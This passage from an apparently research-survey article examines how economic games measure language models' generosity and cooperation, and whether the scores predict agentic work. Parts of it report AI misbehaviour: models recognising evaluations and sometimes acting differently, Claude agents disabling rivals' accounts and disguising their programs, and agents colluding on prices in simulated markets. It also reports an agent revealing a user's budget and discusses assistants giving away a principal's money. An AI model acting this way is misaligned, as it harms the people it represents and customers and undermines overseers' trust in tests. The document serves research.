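Some experimenters also assign the model an identity. Ma gave each model 10,000 randomly generated identities, with details such as age, education, income and personality type, and checked whether each detail changed giving in the direction expected from studies of people. Llama 3.1 405B matched the human pattern on ten of 14 factors and GPT-4o on two. A model could match at most 12, because human studies disagree on the effect of income and do not cover temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are.

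None of the assigned ages, incomes or personality types significantly affected how much GPT-4o gave. It did respond to whether it would meet the recipient and whether it was allowed to take money, both of which are relevant to the decision. Ma treats this result as a failure to behave like a person, but someone looking for a stable disposition could take it as a good sign.

The results for some smaller models are less reliable. Ma discarded every trial in which the model miscalculated the final payoffs, which left 96% of GPT-4o's trials but only 5% of Qwen2.5 7B's.

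Telling a model how selfish to be has much stronger effects. Ferraz, Olah and colleagues (2026), in *When artificial minds negotiate*, assigned 17 open models one of five levels of selfishness in an ultimatum game over €40. Proposers could offer an even split or keep €32 and offer €8. The share of even offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. The rate at which responders accepted the €8 showed no steady trend. It was 69% at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest.

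The fall in offers mostly shows that models follow instructions. The responders are more interesting because they justified their decisions differently. Across both roles, the share of justifications containing the word "fairness" fell from 89% to 9%. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the personality changed what the responders wrote but not what they did, perhaps because training limits how selfishly a model will act.

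Another possible explanation is that the personality did affect responders, but acceptance was a poor way to detect it. Selfish and kind responders both have a reason to accept the €8, and only those who object to the unfairness or want to hurt the proposer have a reason to refuse. At the lowest level, the model was told to put fairness above personal gain, and at the highest, that it was willing to inflict harm. Refusals were most common at those two levels, as we would expect if this explanation were right.

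The flat trend also depended on the prompt. Ferraz and colleagues gave five of the models prompts that stated what each level of selfishness implied for the payoffs. Acceptance then rose with selfishness (a correlation of 0.46, compared with −0.29 under the original prompts).

Wang and colleagues measured a model's preferences separately from how consistently it acts on them. They had models divide points between themselves and another player 25 times, changing how much each point was worth to each side, and scored how well the choices fitted a single fixed preference, with 1 as a perfect score. GPT-4o averaged 0.994 and DeepSeek-V3 0.999, compared with averages of 0.860 to 0.967 in studies of people. Assigned personas did not significantly change these scores, but they did change the models' preferences in the other games.

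So a model can act throughout one conversation as if it has a definite preference, and a different persona can change that apparent preference. The method may explain part of this consistency, because the models could see their earlier answers when making later choices.

### A case where the model mattered more than the prompt

Some evidence points the other way. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (Saponara, Abels and colleagues, October 2026) compared eight models in the centipede game. Two players take turns deciding whether to take 75% of a pot, which ends the game, or pass. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with each pass. Passing is risky because a player who gives up 30 points on the first turn gets only 20 if the other player then takes.

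If nobody took the money in six turns, both players got nothing in one version of the game and equal shares in the other. In both versions, two perfectly selfish players who reason backwards from the end would take the money on the first turn. Depending on the prompt, the model had to either choose as a participant or predict what a participant would choose.

The choice of model affected play more than the version of the game or the prompt did. GPT-5.1 passed on every turn when the game could end in equal shares, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, took the money from the third turn onward. Several other models took it at almost every opportunity. If models had no tendencies of their own, the prompt should have mattered more and the model less.

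This is the best evidence in this section for a stable disposition, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that some of the models may not have understood the game. Most answered questions about the rules correctly more than 97% of the time, but GPT-5.4 Mini, GPT-5.4 Nano and Qwen3.5-9B scored below 23%. Nano and Qwen3.5-9B were also among the models that took the money most consistently, and a player who does not understand the game may well do the same thing in every version of it. People, by contrast, played differently depending on how the game could end.

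The other weakness is that the two prompts were similar. Both labelled the options X and Y, listed the same payoffs and said nothing about who the other player was. The experiment shows that many models' choices stay steady when an instruction changes, but it did not test a change comparable to describing the other player as a friend instead of a rival.

The same models were less consistent when Saponara and colleagues measured their social value orientation, a score based on six choices about how to divide points with someone else. Reversing the order of the options lowered the average score. GPT-5.4 looked self-interested when it chose for itself and prosocial when it predicted a participant's choice. Across the eight models, the researchers found no link between this score and play in the centipede game, although the two should agree at least roughly if they measure the same disposition.

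### When the scoring makes the choice

All these results assume that the researchers recorded what the models chose. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) found that their own benchmark had not always recorded the models' choices correctly. After rereading the transcripts of 1,855 games between seven models, they withdrew several findings they had published in March 2026.

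The benchmark limited every answer to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 words. Some reasoning models hit the limit before answering and returned nothing, so the software filled in a move. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, it recorded empty answers as defections. These filled-in defections made up 78% of the moves by Kimi K2, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The original paper had described Kimi K2 as a skilled strategic defector. In an auction, the software filled in the theoretically best bid, which made models that returned nothing look perfectly rational.

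A separate bug affected the experiment on wording. In that game, players have a private number from 1 to 6, claim a number at least as high and may challenge each other's claims. The researchers described the rules in three ways: as a story, in formal language and as bare payoffs. Their first paper reported that bluffing disappeared in the formal and bare versions, but this was because the analysis read bluffs from an empty field and reported the missing data as zero.

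| Model | Bluffs in story version | Bluffs in formal version | Bluffs in bare version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8% | 67% | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 59% | 59% | 58% |

The figures are for players with a private number of 3 or less. In the corrected results, the effect reverses for GPT-4o-mini, which bluffed about eight times as often without the story, and disappears for Claude Haiku. Pechon-Elkins and Chun add that only the story version used the word "bluff", and that the other two versions displayed the range of permitted claims more prominently. Either difference could have affected GPT-4o-mini, and each model played only ten games in each version.

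Other studies could have similar problems. Wang and colleagues reviewed 12 published papers that ran economic experiments on language models and found that only four reported how many answers were invalid. Cobben and colleagues count an unreadable answer as a failure to choose the best joint outcome, so a model that often broke the format would look less cooperative than it was.

### Is it a fault to respond to wording?

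Many researchers treat sensitivity to wording as a defect. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues argue that a robust agent should respond mainly to incentives and information, not to whether a story is about business or friendship. On this view, a model that yields to friends but never to executives has no general willingness to yield, so any single score depends on which story the experimenter chooses.

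The best reply is that the wording gives relevant information. The word "friend" implies a shared history, likely future dealings and obligations that a payoff table leaves out. People also cooperate at different rates depending on what a game is called, and we don't conclude from this that they have no character. A purchasing agent that treated a long-standing partner exactly like a hostile bidder would do its job badly. Robinson and Burden similarly say that acting rationally in the game theorist's sense is not always ideal, and that researchers still need to work out how context should affect behaviour.

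Both sides can accept that choices change with wording, so more examples will not settle the dispute. It would help to compare wording changes that give the model a reason to act differently with those that do not. If a model responds to relationships and norms, replacing "ally" with "enemy" should change its choices, but replacing "BTC" with "Bitcoin" or option A with option B should not. The evidence so far is mixed. GPT-4o cooperated 28 percentage points more often with allies than with enemies, but swapping the option labels also changed a fifth of its answers. A proper comparison would also give the model exactly the same prompt twice, to show how many answers change by chance.

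Another test is whether models rank in the same order under different framings. If every model cooperates less in a business story but the most cooperative model is still the most cooperative, a score from either story is useful for comparing them. In Lorè and Heydari's results, GPT-4 was the least cooperative of three models in the business versions of chicken and the prisoner's dilemma, but the most cooperative in the versions about friends. The ranking was more stable in Robinson and Burden's results. GPT-4o cooperated more than the other two models in seven of ten topics, and was within about five points of the most cooperative model in the other three. Each comparison covers only three models, which is too few for a firm conclusion.

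Researchers could also test whether a story changes a model's preferences or only its expectations about the other player. In chicken, they could state that the other player has already yielded, then tell the story once about a friend and once about a rival. Expectations would no longer matter because the other player's move would be known. A model with a fixed preference over the payoffs would make the same choice both times. If it still yielded to the friend but went straight against the rival, the relationship would have changed how it weighed the outcomes. Defenders of context sensitivity could accept that result, but they would have to give up the idea that one number describes the model's generosity.

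They would then need to show that the model responds to relationships in a regular way. Robinson and Burden predicted each model's choices from the topic, the relationship, the type of world and the order of the options, and were right 70% to 74% of the time. Always guessing a model's more common choice would have been right about 53% to 59% of the time, so the responses are far from random. But one of the four predictors was the order of the options, which should not affect a good agent's choices. Another was the topic, so the method could not predict choices in topics missing from the data. A stricter test would be to work out how a model treats allies and rivals in stories about politics and sport, then use that to predict its choices in stories about trade that describe those relationships in different words.

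## Whose money it is: missing stakes, acting for others and recognising the test

A game's payoffs are supposed to matter to the player, whatever story surrounds the game. This is doubtful for a language model, which usually receives nothing however it plays.

### Gifts that cost nothing

The objection has two premises and two steps:

1. Giving is evidence of concern for others because it costs the giver something.
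2. A model that "keeps" ten dollars receives no money, and would have no use for it.
3. The model's gift therefore costs it nothing.
4. So the gift shows only what the model says a giver should do.

The first premise isn't true of every kind act, since telling a stranger the time takes almost no effort and still helps them. But in most of these experiments the recipient does not exist, so the gift benefits nobody and is a statement about how to divide money rather than a prosocial act.

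Cost also matters to what a researcher can infer. Fehr and Schmidt's formula takes for granted that dictators value their own money. Suppose a dictator's own payoff counts with a weight of *w*:

utility = *w* × own payoff − *b* × (own payoff − other's payoff)

Up to an even split, each extra dollar given changes the dictator's utility by 2*b* − *w*. A person with a *w* of 1 gives half only if *b* is above 0.5, which is a considerable dislike of being ahead. A player who places no value on money has a *w* of 0 and gives half if *b* is at all above 0, so an even split from such a player could reflect an extremely faint preference for equality.

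Einwiller and colleagues found that when models departed from an even split in the dictator game, most tended to give away more than half, and Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money. The researchers' possible explanations include a lack of self-interest, biases from training and a reliance on fairness as a safe answer, but they say these causes are difficult to separate.

The second premise is true of money, but some models play as if the payoffs mattered to them. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in one dictator game and, as a proposer, worked out how little it could offer. It may have been playing the part of someone who wants money, as a chess program plays to win without caring about chess. In that case the objection applies to stingy models too, because a model gains nothing by keeping imaginary money. DeepSeek-R1's small gifts are therefore no better evidence of greed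 than GPT-4o's even splits are of kindness.

### A rule that matters later

Defenders of the games can accept all of this and still find the scores useful. In their view, a game measures a model's policy for dividing things, and that policy matters once the model controls something real. If a model with access to a bank account splits a surplus evenly, the recipients get their shares whether or not the model cares about them.

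This reply is stronger for models than for people, because a person knows whether the experimenter will pay, while a model has only its input to go on. If two prompts are identical, the model's chance of giving any particular answer is the same for both, even if only one is connected to a bank account. Missing stakes can therefore distort a forecast only if the input differs between the test and the real task.

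In practice, a ten-dollar prompt leaves out most of what a real task includes. The policy reply therefore shows only that an answer given with nothing at stake could predict conduct when something is at stake.

### What people do when nothing is at stake

A second reply is that people's choices about imaginary money are informative, so a model's might be too. Two recent experiments compared real and hypothetical payment. Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, had 1,195 people in the United Kingdom divide £1 with a stranger, and later had another 308 people divide £5. Mitani and Hanaki (2025), in *Pay a lot to a few instead of a bit to all!*, asked 1,341 people in Japan how much of a sum they would donate to UNICEF.

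| Experiment | Sum | Average share given, real money | Average share given, hypothetical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues | £1 | about 42% | about 42% |
| Brañas-Garza and colleagues | £5 | 31% | 41% |
| Mitani and Hanaki | 100 yen | 34% | 37% |
| Mitani and Hanaki | 1,000 yen | 18% | 30% |

Using real money made little difference when the sum was tiny and a clear difference when it was larger. Still, people seem to have taken the size of an imaginary sum seriously. In the Japanese experiment, they gave 37% of an imaginary 100 yen but only 16% of an imaginary 10,000 yen. They also gave a smaller share of larger sums when the money was real.

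Comparisons between people suffer more from the lack of payment. In the £1 experiment, people playing for hypothetical money were about 6 to 10 percentage points more likely to choose an even or nearly even split, and slightly less likely to give everything away. *Imagine being a nice guy* similarly reports that small real payments reduced equal splits and increased both spiteful and generous choices. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* compares two nearly identical studies, one with payment and one without. Without payment, people tended more towards equal splits whatever their personality, so their choices revealed less about them. The language models that split the money evenly almost every time look like an extreme case of this.

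Many human participants may not have believed that the money was imaginary. Brañas-Garza and colleagues asked 299 more people how likely it was that anyone would receive real money. Among those whose instructions called the payments hypothetical, the average answer was 30%, and fewer than three in ten were sure that nobody would be paid. The average was 40% among those told to "imagine" the decision, and it fell to 10% only when the instructions said that the money was unfortunately not real. The published version, *Paying £1(£5) or nothing in dictator games* (2026), suggests that this confusion may explain why hypothetical and paid results are often so similar. If so, the similarity is weak evidence about how a player who really has nothing to gain would behave.

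Someone who imagines dividing £5 can also draw on years of spending, saving and giving away money, while a model has text about people doing so and whatever its developer later trained it to do. The human results show that people's hypothetical choices can carry information about their real ones, but not that a model's do.

Researchers could try to give a model something to lose. For example, they could allow it 20 web searches for a difficult task and let it pass some to another agent. Each search it gave away would make the task harder. But the model is doing the task for a user, who would bear most of the loss.

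### Half of the principal's $100

The same is true of most money that a model handles at work. Suppose an airline pays a traveller $100 for a delayed flight, and the money goes into an account that the traveller's AI assistant controls. Another passenger, who got nothing, asks for a share, and the assistant sends $50.

A dictator game would record a gift of 50% in each of three different cases. If the traveller had told the assistant to use the money however it liked, the transfer could be generous. If the traveller needed the money for rent and had asked the assistant to keep it safe, the transfer would be a breach of duty. If the traveller had said to share any compensation equally with passengers who missed out, the assistant would have been following an instruction, so the transfer would be little evidence of what it would have done otherwise.

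The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, treats these cases differently. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that an agent's duty of loyalty includes passing all the benefits of its actions to the principal, so an agent breaches that duty if it deprives the principal of a benefit by putting its own values first. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test for AI systems that bargain on a person's behalf, translates such duties into events that software can check. One check is whether the agent takes binding steps only within its authority and asks before going further. A careful assistant would probably ask the traveller what to do with the airline's money, but the usual dictator prompt rules this out by requiring a number.

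To tell the explanations apart, researchers could vary who owns the money and what the principal has asked for. The table shows how much of the $100 each of four imaginary assistants would give.

| Assistant | Its own money, no instruction | Principal's money, no instruction | Principal's money, told to keep all it can | Principal's money, told to share equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generous but loyal | $50 | $0, or asks first | $0 | $50 |
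| Generous at the principal's expense | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Obedient and otherwise indifferent | No clear prediction | $0, or asks first | $0 | $50 |
| Splits any sum in half by habit | $50 | $50 | $50 | $50 |

The third column separates the assistants that respect the principal's wishes from those that do not. Only the first column could reveal generosity in a loyal assistant, but a model might give away its "own" $100 simply because it has no use for money. Researchers could first ask the model to choose a charity to receive whatever it keeps, so that each dollar given to the passenger would mean a dollar less for that charity. The second and fourth assistants behave identically in every column, and telling them apart would require a further change, such as tripling whatever the passenger receives.

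People are much less willing to share money they have earned. *Neural correlates of economic game playing* describes two double-blind experiments designed to make dictators feel as unobserved as possible. When the experimenter supplied the money, 64% of dictators kept all of it, compared with 95% when they had earned it. An assistant's position differs from theirs because it would be guarding someone else's money.

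It isn't always obvious who the principal is, either. *AI Agents and the Law* gives the example of a shopping assistant whose operator has secretly instructed it to favour certain sellers, even when the user could pay less elsewhere. To the user, the assistant looks oddly generous to sellers, but it is obeying the company that deployed it. An experiment on generosity therefore has to control the operator's instructions as well as the user's.

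An agent that negotiates for someone has to be loyal to that person while talking to another. *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (2026) points out that an ordinary chatbot doesn't face this conflict, because the user is the only other party. If an agent habitually helps whoever it is talking to, it can harm the person it represents. In a rental negotiation described in *Loyal Agents* (2026), for instance, GPT-5.5 revealed a user's budget. A high score in the dictator game could reflect the same habit, in which case a buyer might reasonably prefer a model with a lower one.

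### What people think a delegate should do

A model acting for someone can be judged by its loyalty and also by what the person on the other side considers fair. The January 2026 study by Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether views of fairness change when a model acts for a person. Participants used a four-point scale to rate how socially appropriate various actions were, and earned a bonus if a rating matched the most common one in their group. The ratings therefore show what people believe the shared norm is, which may differ from their private opinions.

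Besides the British experiment on the dictator game, the study included one on the ultimatum game, in which a representative sample of 1,505 people in the United States rated how appropriate it would be to reject each possible offer. One group considered a game between two people, another a game in which a model made the offer on behalf of a person, and the third a game in which a model responded on behalf of a person.

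| Model's role | What participants rated | Difference from a person in the same role |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Each split of £10 | Less appropriate for gifts of £0 to £7, no clear difference above that |
| Proposer | A person's rejection of the model's offer | Rejection more appropriate for offers above half, no clear difference for the rest |
| Responder | The model's rejection of a person's offer | No clear difference |

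The model dictator got lower ratings even for an equal split, though this was still rated its most appropriate choice. The gap was largest when it gave £4, at 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about a third of the distance between two neighbouring answers.

The result for proposers is more surprising. Participants were no more willing to approve of rejecting low offers from a model than from a person, but they were more willing to approve of rejecting very generous offers from a model. Niszczota and Antoniou interpret this as an objection to unfairness towards the person the model represents. They conclude that a model should be neither ungenerous nor too generous with that person's money, which would count against the models that offer two-thirds of the pot. The ratings also cannot rule out that participants suspected the very generous offers were mistakes.

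An assistant that splits the money evenly can thus follow the public norm and still breach its duty of loyalty. The participants judged as outsiders, and in the British experiment they learned only that a person had delegated the decision, not what that person wanted. Niszczota and Antoniou cite an earlier finding that people think a self-driving car should sacrifice its driver to save more lives, but would not want to own such a car. People might likewise approve of even-handed assistants in general but want their own to keep the money for them. Researchers would have to ask the principals to find out.

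### Games the models have read about

Even if a test made clear whose money it was, a model could still repeat the usual answer without considering the payoffs, because these games are so common in training text.

One way to check is to change the payoffs so that the usual answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* does this with an altered ultimatum game, in which a responder who rejects an offer gets 40 points out of 100 instead of nothing. Rejecting an offer of 37 then earns more than accepting it, although people would usually accept that offer in the ordinary game. Twelve models received the same offers, from 10 to 50 points, in both versions.

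Only the one model with special training in reasoning put its cut-off for accepting offers where the new payoffs required. Two others moved their cut-off part of the way, and two moved it in the wrong direction. Three had no cut-off at all. Another had a cut-off only in the altered game, and it was where people put theirs in the ordinary game.

That last model is the most likely to be reciting a familiar result. The others mostly failed to respond properly to the payoffs, which casts just as much doubt on the idea that their choices express preferences over money. All twelve were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the largest current models may do better.

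### Noticing a test and acting on it

A model can also recognise that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, without knowing the particular game. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to say whether each of 746 records of conversations and working sessions came from an evaluation or from real use.

The researchers scored each model on how well it ranked evaluations as more test-like than real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Given one record of an evaluation and one of real use, a model scoring 0.89 would rank the evaluation as more test-like about 89% of the time. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest.

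These scores measure what models can do when asked, but models raise the subject of testing much less often unprompted. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test in less than 5% of their written reasoning under every condition. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites a rate of roughly 9% for Claude Opus 4.7 in one alignment evaluation. But rates vary widely between models and tests, and Li and colleagues cite an Anthropic report in which the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% during training. A model may also recognise a test without writing that down, so low rates do not show that it failed to notice.

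Evidence that noticing a test changes a model's behaviour is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which researchers inserted or removed thoughts about being tested in a model's reasoning. This changed how often models took covert actions in one experiment, but had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models in another. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* reports that when 371 role-playing prompts were rewritten to look more like real use, deception fell by 12.4% and honesty rose by 5.3%. This is the opposite of the usual worry, which is that models behave better when they suspect a test. But rewriting a prompt changes more than how realistic it looks, so the effect may have another cause.

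None of these experiments measured play in an economic game. There appears to be no direct evidence yet that recognising a test changes how much a model gives or how often it cooperates. The closest result is the fall in cooperation when a bare table of payoffs replaced a story, but that has other possible explanations. A cleaner experiment would keep the game's prompt the same, insert a thought such as "this looks like a test" into the model's reasoning, and compare how much the model gives with and without it.

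A model that recognises a prisoner's dilemma may give the textbook answer and defect, while one that suspects its kindness is being tested may cooperate. People also behave differently when they feel watched. In the ordinary experiment described in *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, 21% of dictators kept everything, compared with 64% under double-blind conditions.

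## From game scores to working tasks: do the games predict anything?

Doubts about what a model values or recognises would matter less if its game scores still predicted how it behaves on working tasks. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026) tested this on 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The models played six group games and then wrote scientific reports in teams.

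### Six games and a shared budget

In each game, ten copies of one model play in two groups of five. Most games last five rounds, and the players see what happened in earlier rounds.

- Weakest link: each player chooses an effort from 0 to 10 and earns twice the lowest effort anyone chose, minus their own effort.
- Common pool: each player takes up to 10 tokens from a pool of 100. Whatever is left triples, and all ten players share it equally.
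- Common pool with fines: the same game, but players can then pay one token to destroy two belonging to a member of their own group.
- Collective risk: over ten rounds, the players must contribute 100 tokens between them or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings.
- O-ring: each player pays to withdraw units from a shared pool and puts them into their team's work. One very weak contribution ruins the project, as a faulty O-ring seal destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.
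- Public goods: each player divides ten tokens between themselves, their own group and all ten players.

A model's score in each game is its average choice, such as its effort in the weakest-link game.

For the working task, four teams of two or three agents, all running on the same model, analysed a dataset in sequence. The first team described the data, the second built a statistical model, the third evaluated it and the fourth wrote the report. The researchers had generated the data, so they knew which patterns a good report should find. All four teams drew on one budget of between $0.50 and $10, and a team that spent too much could leave the others unable to finish. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, graded the reports from 17,388 runs for accuracy, quality and completeness.

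The statistical analysis first treats a model's average in a game as an imprecise measure of its underlying tendency, and gives less weight to averages from more variable play. It then estimates how report scores change with each tendency while holding the other variables constant, including the other five game scores, the model's size, its results on tests of knowledge, mathematics and instruction-following, and the conditions of the task.

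The table gives the main results. Report scores run from 0 to 1, and each figure is the change in report score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in game score.

| Game score | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link: effort | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Common pool: tokens taken | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 |
| Common pool with fines: tokens taken | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
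| Collective risk: contribution | +0.002 | +0.013 | −0.023 |
| O-ring: units withdrawn | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
| Public goods: given to own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

The estimated range of plausible values excludes zero for every figure except one of the 18, the +0.043 for the common pool and completeness. O-ring withdrawal is the most consistent predictor, since models that withdrew more wrote worse reports on all three measures.

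The analysis controls for general ability, so these links are not simply due to better models doing better at everything. The games are also quick, with all six taking about 1.5 minutes to play once, compared with 10.4 minutes for one run of the report-writing task. Kumar and colleagues estimate that about 20 repetitions give a reliable score, so a company could screen a model in about the time it takes to produce three reports.

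### What the predictors mean

The O-ring result is harder to interpret than it looks. Players in this game contribute by withdrawing units, although that sounds greedy, and they lose points for every unit they withdraw. If all ten players withdraw six units each, both teams just reach the required output and everyone earns 14 points. If they all withdraw five, the project fails and everyone loses five points. A player who expects the others to contribute nothing does best by withdrawing nothing.

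A model that cuts its withdrawals from ten units to six saves resources without making the project fail, while one that cuts them from six to zero abandons its team. The analysis fits a straight line, so it predicts better reports in both cases. The negative figures could reflect thrift, which would help on a tight budget, but they don't show that models that invest more in their team do better work.

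Of the six games, the public goods game is the closest to a standard test of cooperation. Models that gave more to their group wrote higher-quality reports, but those reports were less accurate and much less complete. Models that chose higher effort in the weakest-link game wrote more accurate reports, but these were lower in quality and less complete. Someone choosing a model for its cooperativeness would need to know which of these outcomes mattered most, and would sometimes have to pick the model that cooperated less in the games.

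The largest figures in the table are probably the least informative. The two common-pool games are nearly identical, so models that take a lot in one are likely to take a lot in the other. When two predictors overlap like this, an analysis can produce a large positive figure for one and a large negative figure for the other, with little evidence for either alone. For quality, the figures are +0.651 and −0.520, which sum to +0.131. When the researchers estimated the game tendencies separately from the report scores, the figures shrank to +0.418 and −0.261, but their sum hardly changed, at +0.157. The O-ring figures changed less, and were −0.022, −0.129 and −0.214 in the separate estimate.

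The small number of models is another limitation. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and task conditions, but each model has the same game scores in all of its combinations, so there are only 41 sets of scores to compare. From these, the analysis produces estimates for six game scores and five measures of ability and type. The formula for report scores also doesn't account for other differences between models, so it treats the about 85 results from each model as independent evidence. The published ranges therefore probably understate the uncertainty.

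The study comes closer to an experiment when it tests theory-of-mind prompting, which asks a model to consider what others are thinking. In the games, this prompting moved play toward the group's best outcome by about 3.5% of the distance between selfish play and that outcome. A similar prompt made reports a little more complete but had no clear effect on their accuracy or quality. If better play caused better work, all three might have improved. But the change in play was so small that any resulting improvement in the reports could have been too small to detect.

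The task also involved little conflict of interest. The agents were copies of one model working on the same report, and none of them gained from another's failure. A good report is evidence that they coordinated, but not that they cared about anyone. The researchers looked for cooperative language in the teams' discussions and found no significant link between it and how cooperatively the models had played the games.

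The study also does not directly test the three one-shot games. None of its six games is a dictator game, an ultimatum game or chicken, and all six last several rounds.

### Separating willingness from skill

A team can write a bad report because its agents don't help each other or because they are bad at statistics. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, found a way to distinguish failures to help from lack of ability. Ten copies of a model each held pieces of information that the others needed for their tasks. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece and kept a copy, and the instructions told every agent to maximise the group's total revenue.

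The researchers then automated one side of the exchange at a time. When software made all the requests, the agents mainly had to decide whether to answer them, so a low score suggested unwillingness. When software answered all the requests, a low score suggested a lack of skill. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the number possible with perfect play.

| Model | Nothing automated | Requests automated | Answers automated |
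|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31% | 86% | 26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

When nothing was automated, OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash both did badly, apparently for opposite reasons. o3 could do the tasks when it received the information, while Gemini shared information readily but was poor at asking for it. General ability did not predict performance across the eight models tested, though that is a small sample.

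The method isn't perfect. Automating the requests should not lower a team's score, but o3-mini's fell from 50% to 17%, even though it had answered 95% of requests in the ordinary version. It may have handled so many automatic requests poorly, in which case the low score partly reflects skill.

These results also show that a model can fail to help even when it would lose nothing by helping. Most economic games measure whether a player will give something up for others, and a model that does so in a game might still ignore a colleague's request.

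### Matching the test to the task

A short test may predict behaviour better if it resembles the task. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, using questionnaires instead of games. They gave the questionnaires to 11 models and then observed how the models behaved in four tasks. Some questions were about the Big Five personality traits, such as whether the model saw itself as cautious. Others were about the task itself, such as whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in a particular card game.

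The researchers varied the system prompt and other settings, then checked whether a model's answers and behaviour changed together. The broad personality questions barely predicted behaviour, with correlations of at most 0.07 in the three tasks where a positive link was expected. The specific questions predicted it much better, but often only when they came before the task in the same conversation.

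| Behaviour | Specific questions, same conversation | Specific questions, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy (giving in to others' opinions) | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive link overall between their answers and their behaviour when the questions and the task were in separate conversations. The questions seem to have influenced the behaviour they were supposed to predict. On sycophancy, for example, the models gave fairly similar answers in both set-ups, but their behaviour in one did not predict their behaviour in the other.

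The implicit bias result raises a different problem, because the link was stable but in the opposite direction to the one expected. Stronger intentions to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers. A test can therefore be a good predictor and still mislead anyone who assumes it measures what its name says.

Assigning personas generally made the models' descriptions of themselves more consistent between conversations, but it did not create a link between those descriptions and behaviour in any of the nine models that had lacked one.

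Like the broad questions, a bare dictator game mentions no job, customer or employer, although those questions came from a questionnaire rather than a game, and none of the four tasks involved sharing money. A version about a supplier's billing error might better predict what a model does in a working task, just as the dictator game predicted people's donations better once it resembled a street collection. Researchers would have to run the game and the task in separate conversations, because otherwise the model might treat the supplier well only because it had just been asked about sharing.

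### A cooperative model in a conflict at work

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of the 25 models in Affonso's repeated games. It behaved very differently in a conflict during a working task, which Anthropic, its developer, describes in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). Three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed.

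All the Claude models tested soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. The agents disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their own programs. The researchers ran the conflict 120 times with each model. In most of the runs with Opus 4.6, either one agent locked the others out or the conflict never ended. 98% of the runs with Mythos 5, a newer model, ended in a truce.

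The conflict resembles chicken, because any agent could give way and a continued fight might leave the program unusable for everyone. But in a game of chicken, the players know from the start what each outcome is worth and who controls what. Here the agents had to work that out, and they mistook conflicting instructions for hostility. When they made peace, they had often realised that the others were also following orders.

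The conflict shows that a model with a high cooperation score can still behave aggressively when nobody has told it what game it is in. But one model's behaviour in one conflict can't show whether the games predict behaviour in working tasks. The conflict also involved only Claude models, so it gives no ranking across developers to compare with Affonso's.

### When the players cooperate at someone else's expense

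Even an accurate forecast of cooperation might not be good news for everyone, because sellers who agree to keep prices high are cooperating too.

Anthropic also placed three to eight agents in a simulated market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate directly, they watched the public listings and matched each other's prices to the penny.

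A similar case comes from Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs in which models run vending machines for a year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a contest between Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, which could email each other under pseudonyms. According to a TechCrunch account quoted by Reece (2026), the models were paying $1.50 a bottle for drinks when Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14.

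Suppose the machines together sell 100 bottles a day. (The sales figures and the competitive price here are invented.) At $1.60 a bottle, the sellers make a total profit of $10. At $2.15 they make $65, and their customers pay $55 more. If 20 customers don't buy at the higher price, the sellers still make $52, and the other 80 customers pay $44 more.

A payoff table for the sellers would record only their gains. Like the arms-race games in GT-HARMBENCH, it would leave out people who bear much of the harm, in this case the customers. A researcher would count keeping to the $2.15 agreement as cooperation and Sol's $2.14 price as defection, although the lower price saved customers a cent and could have started a price war that saved them more.

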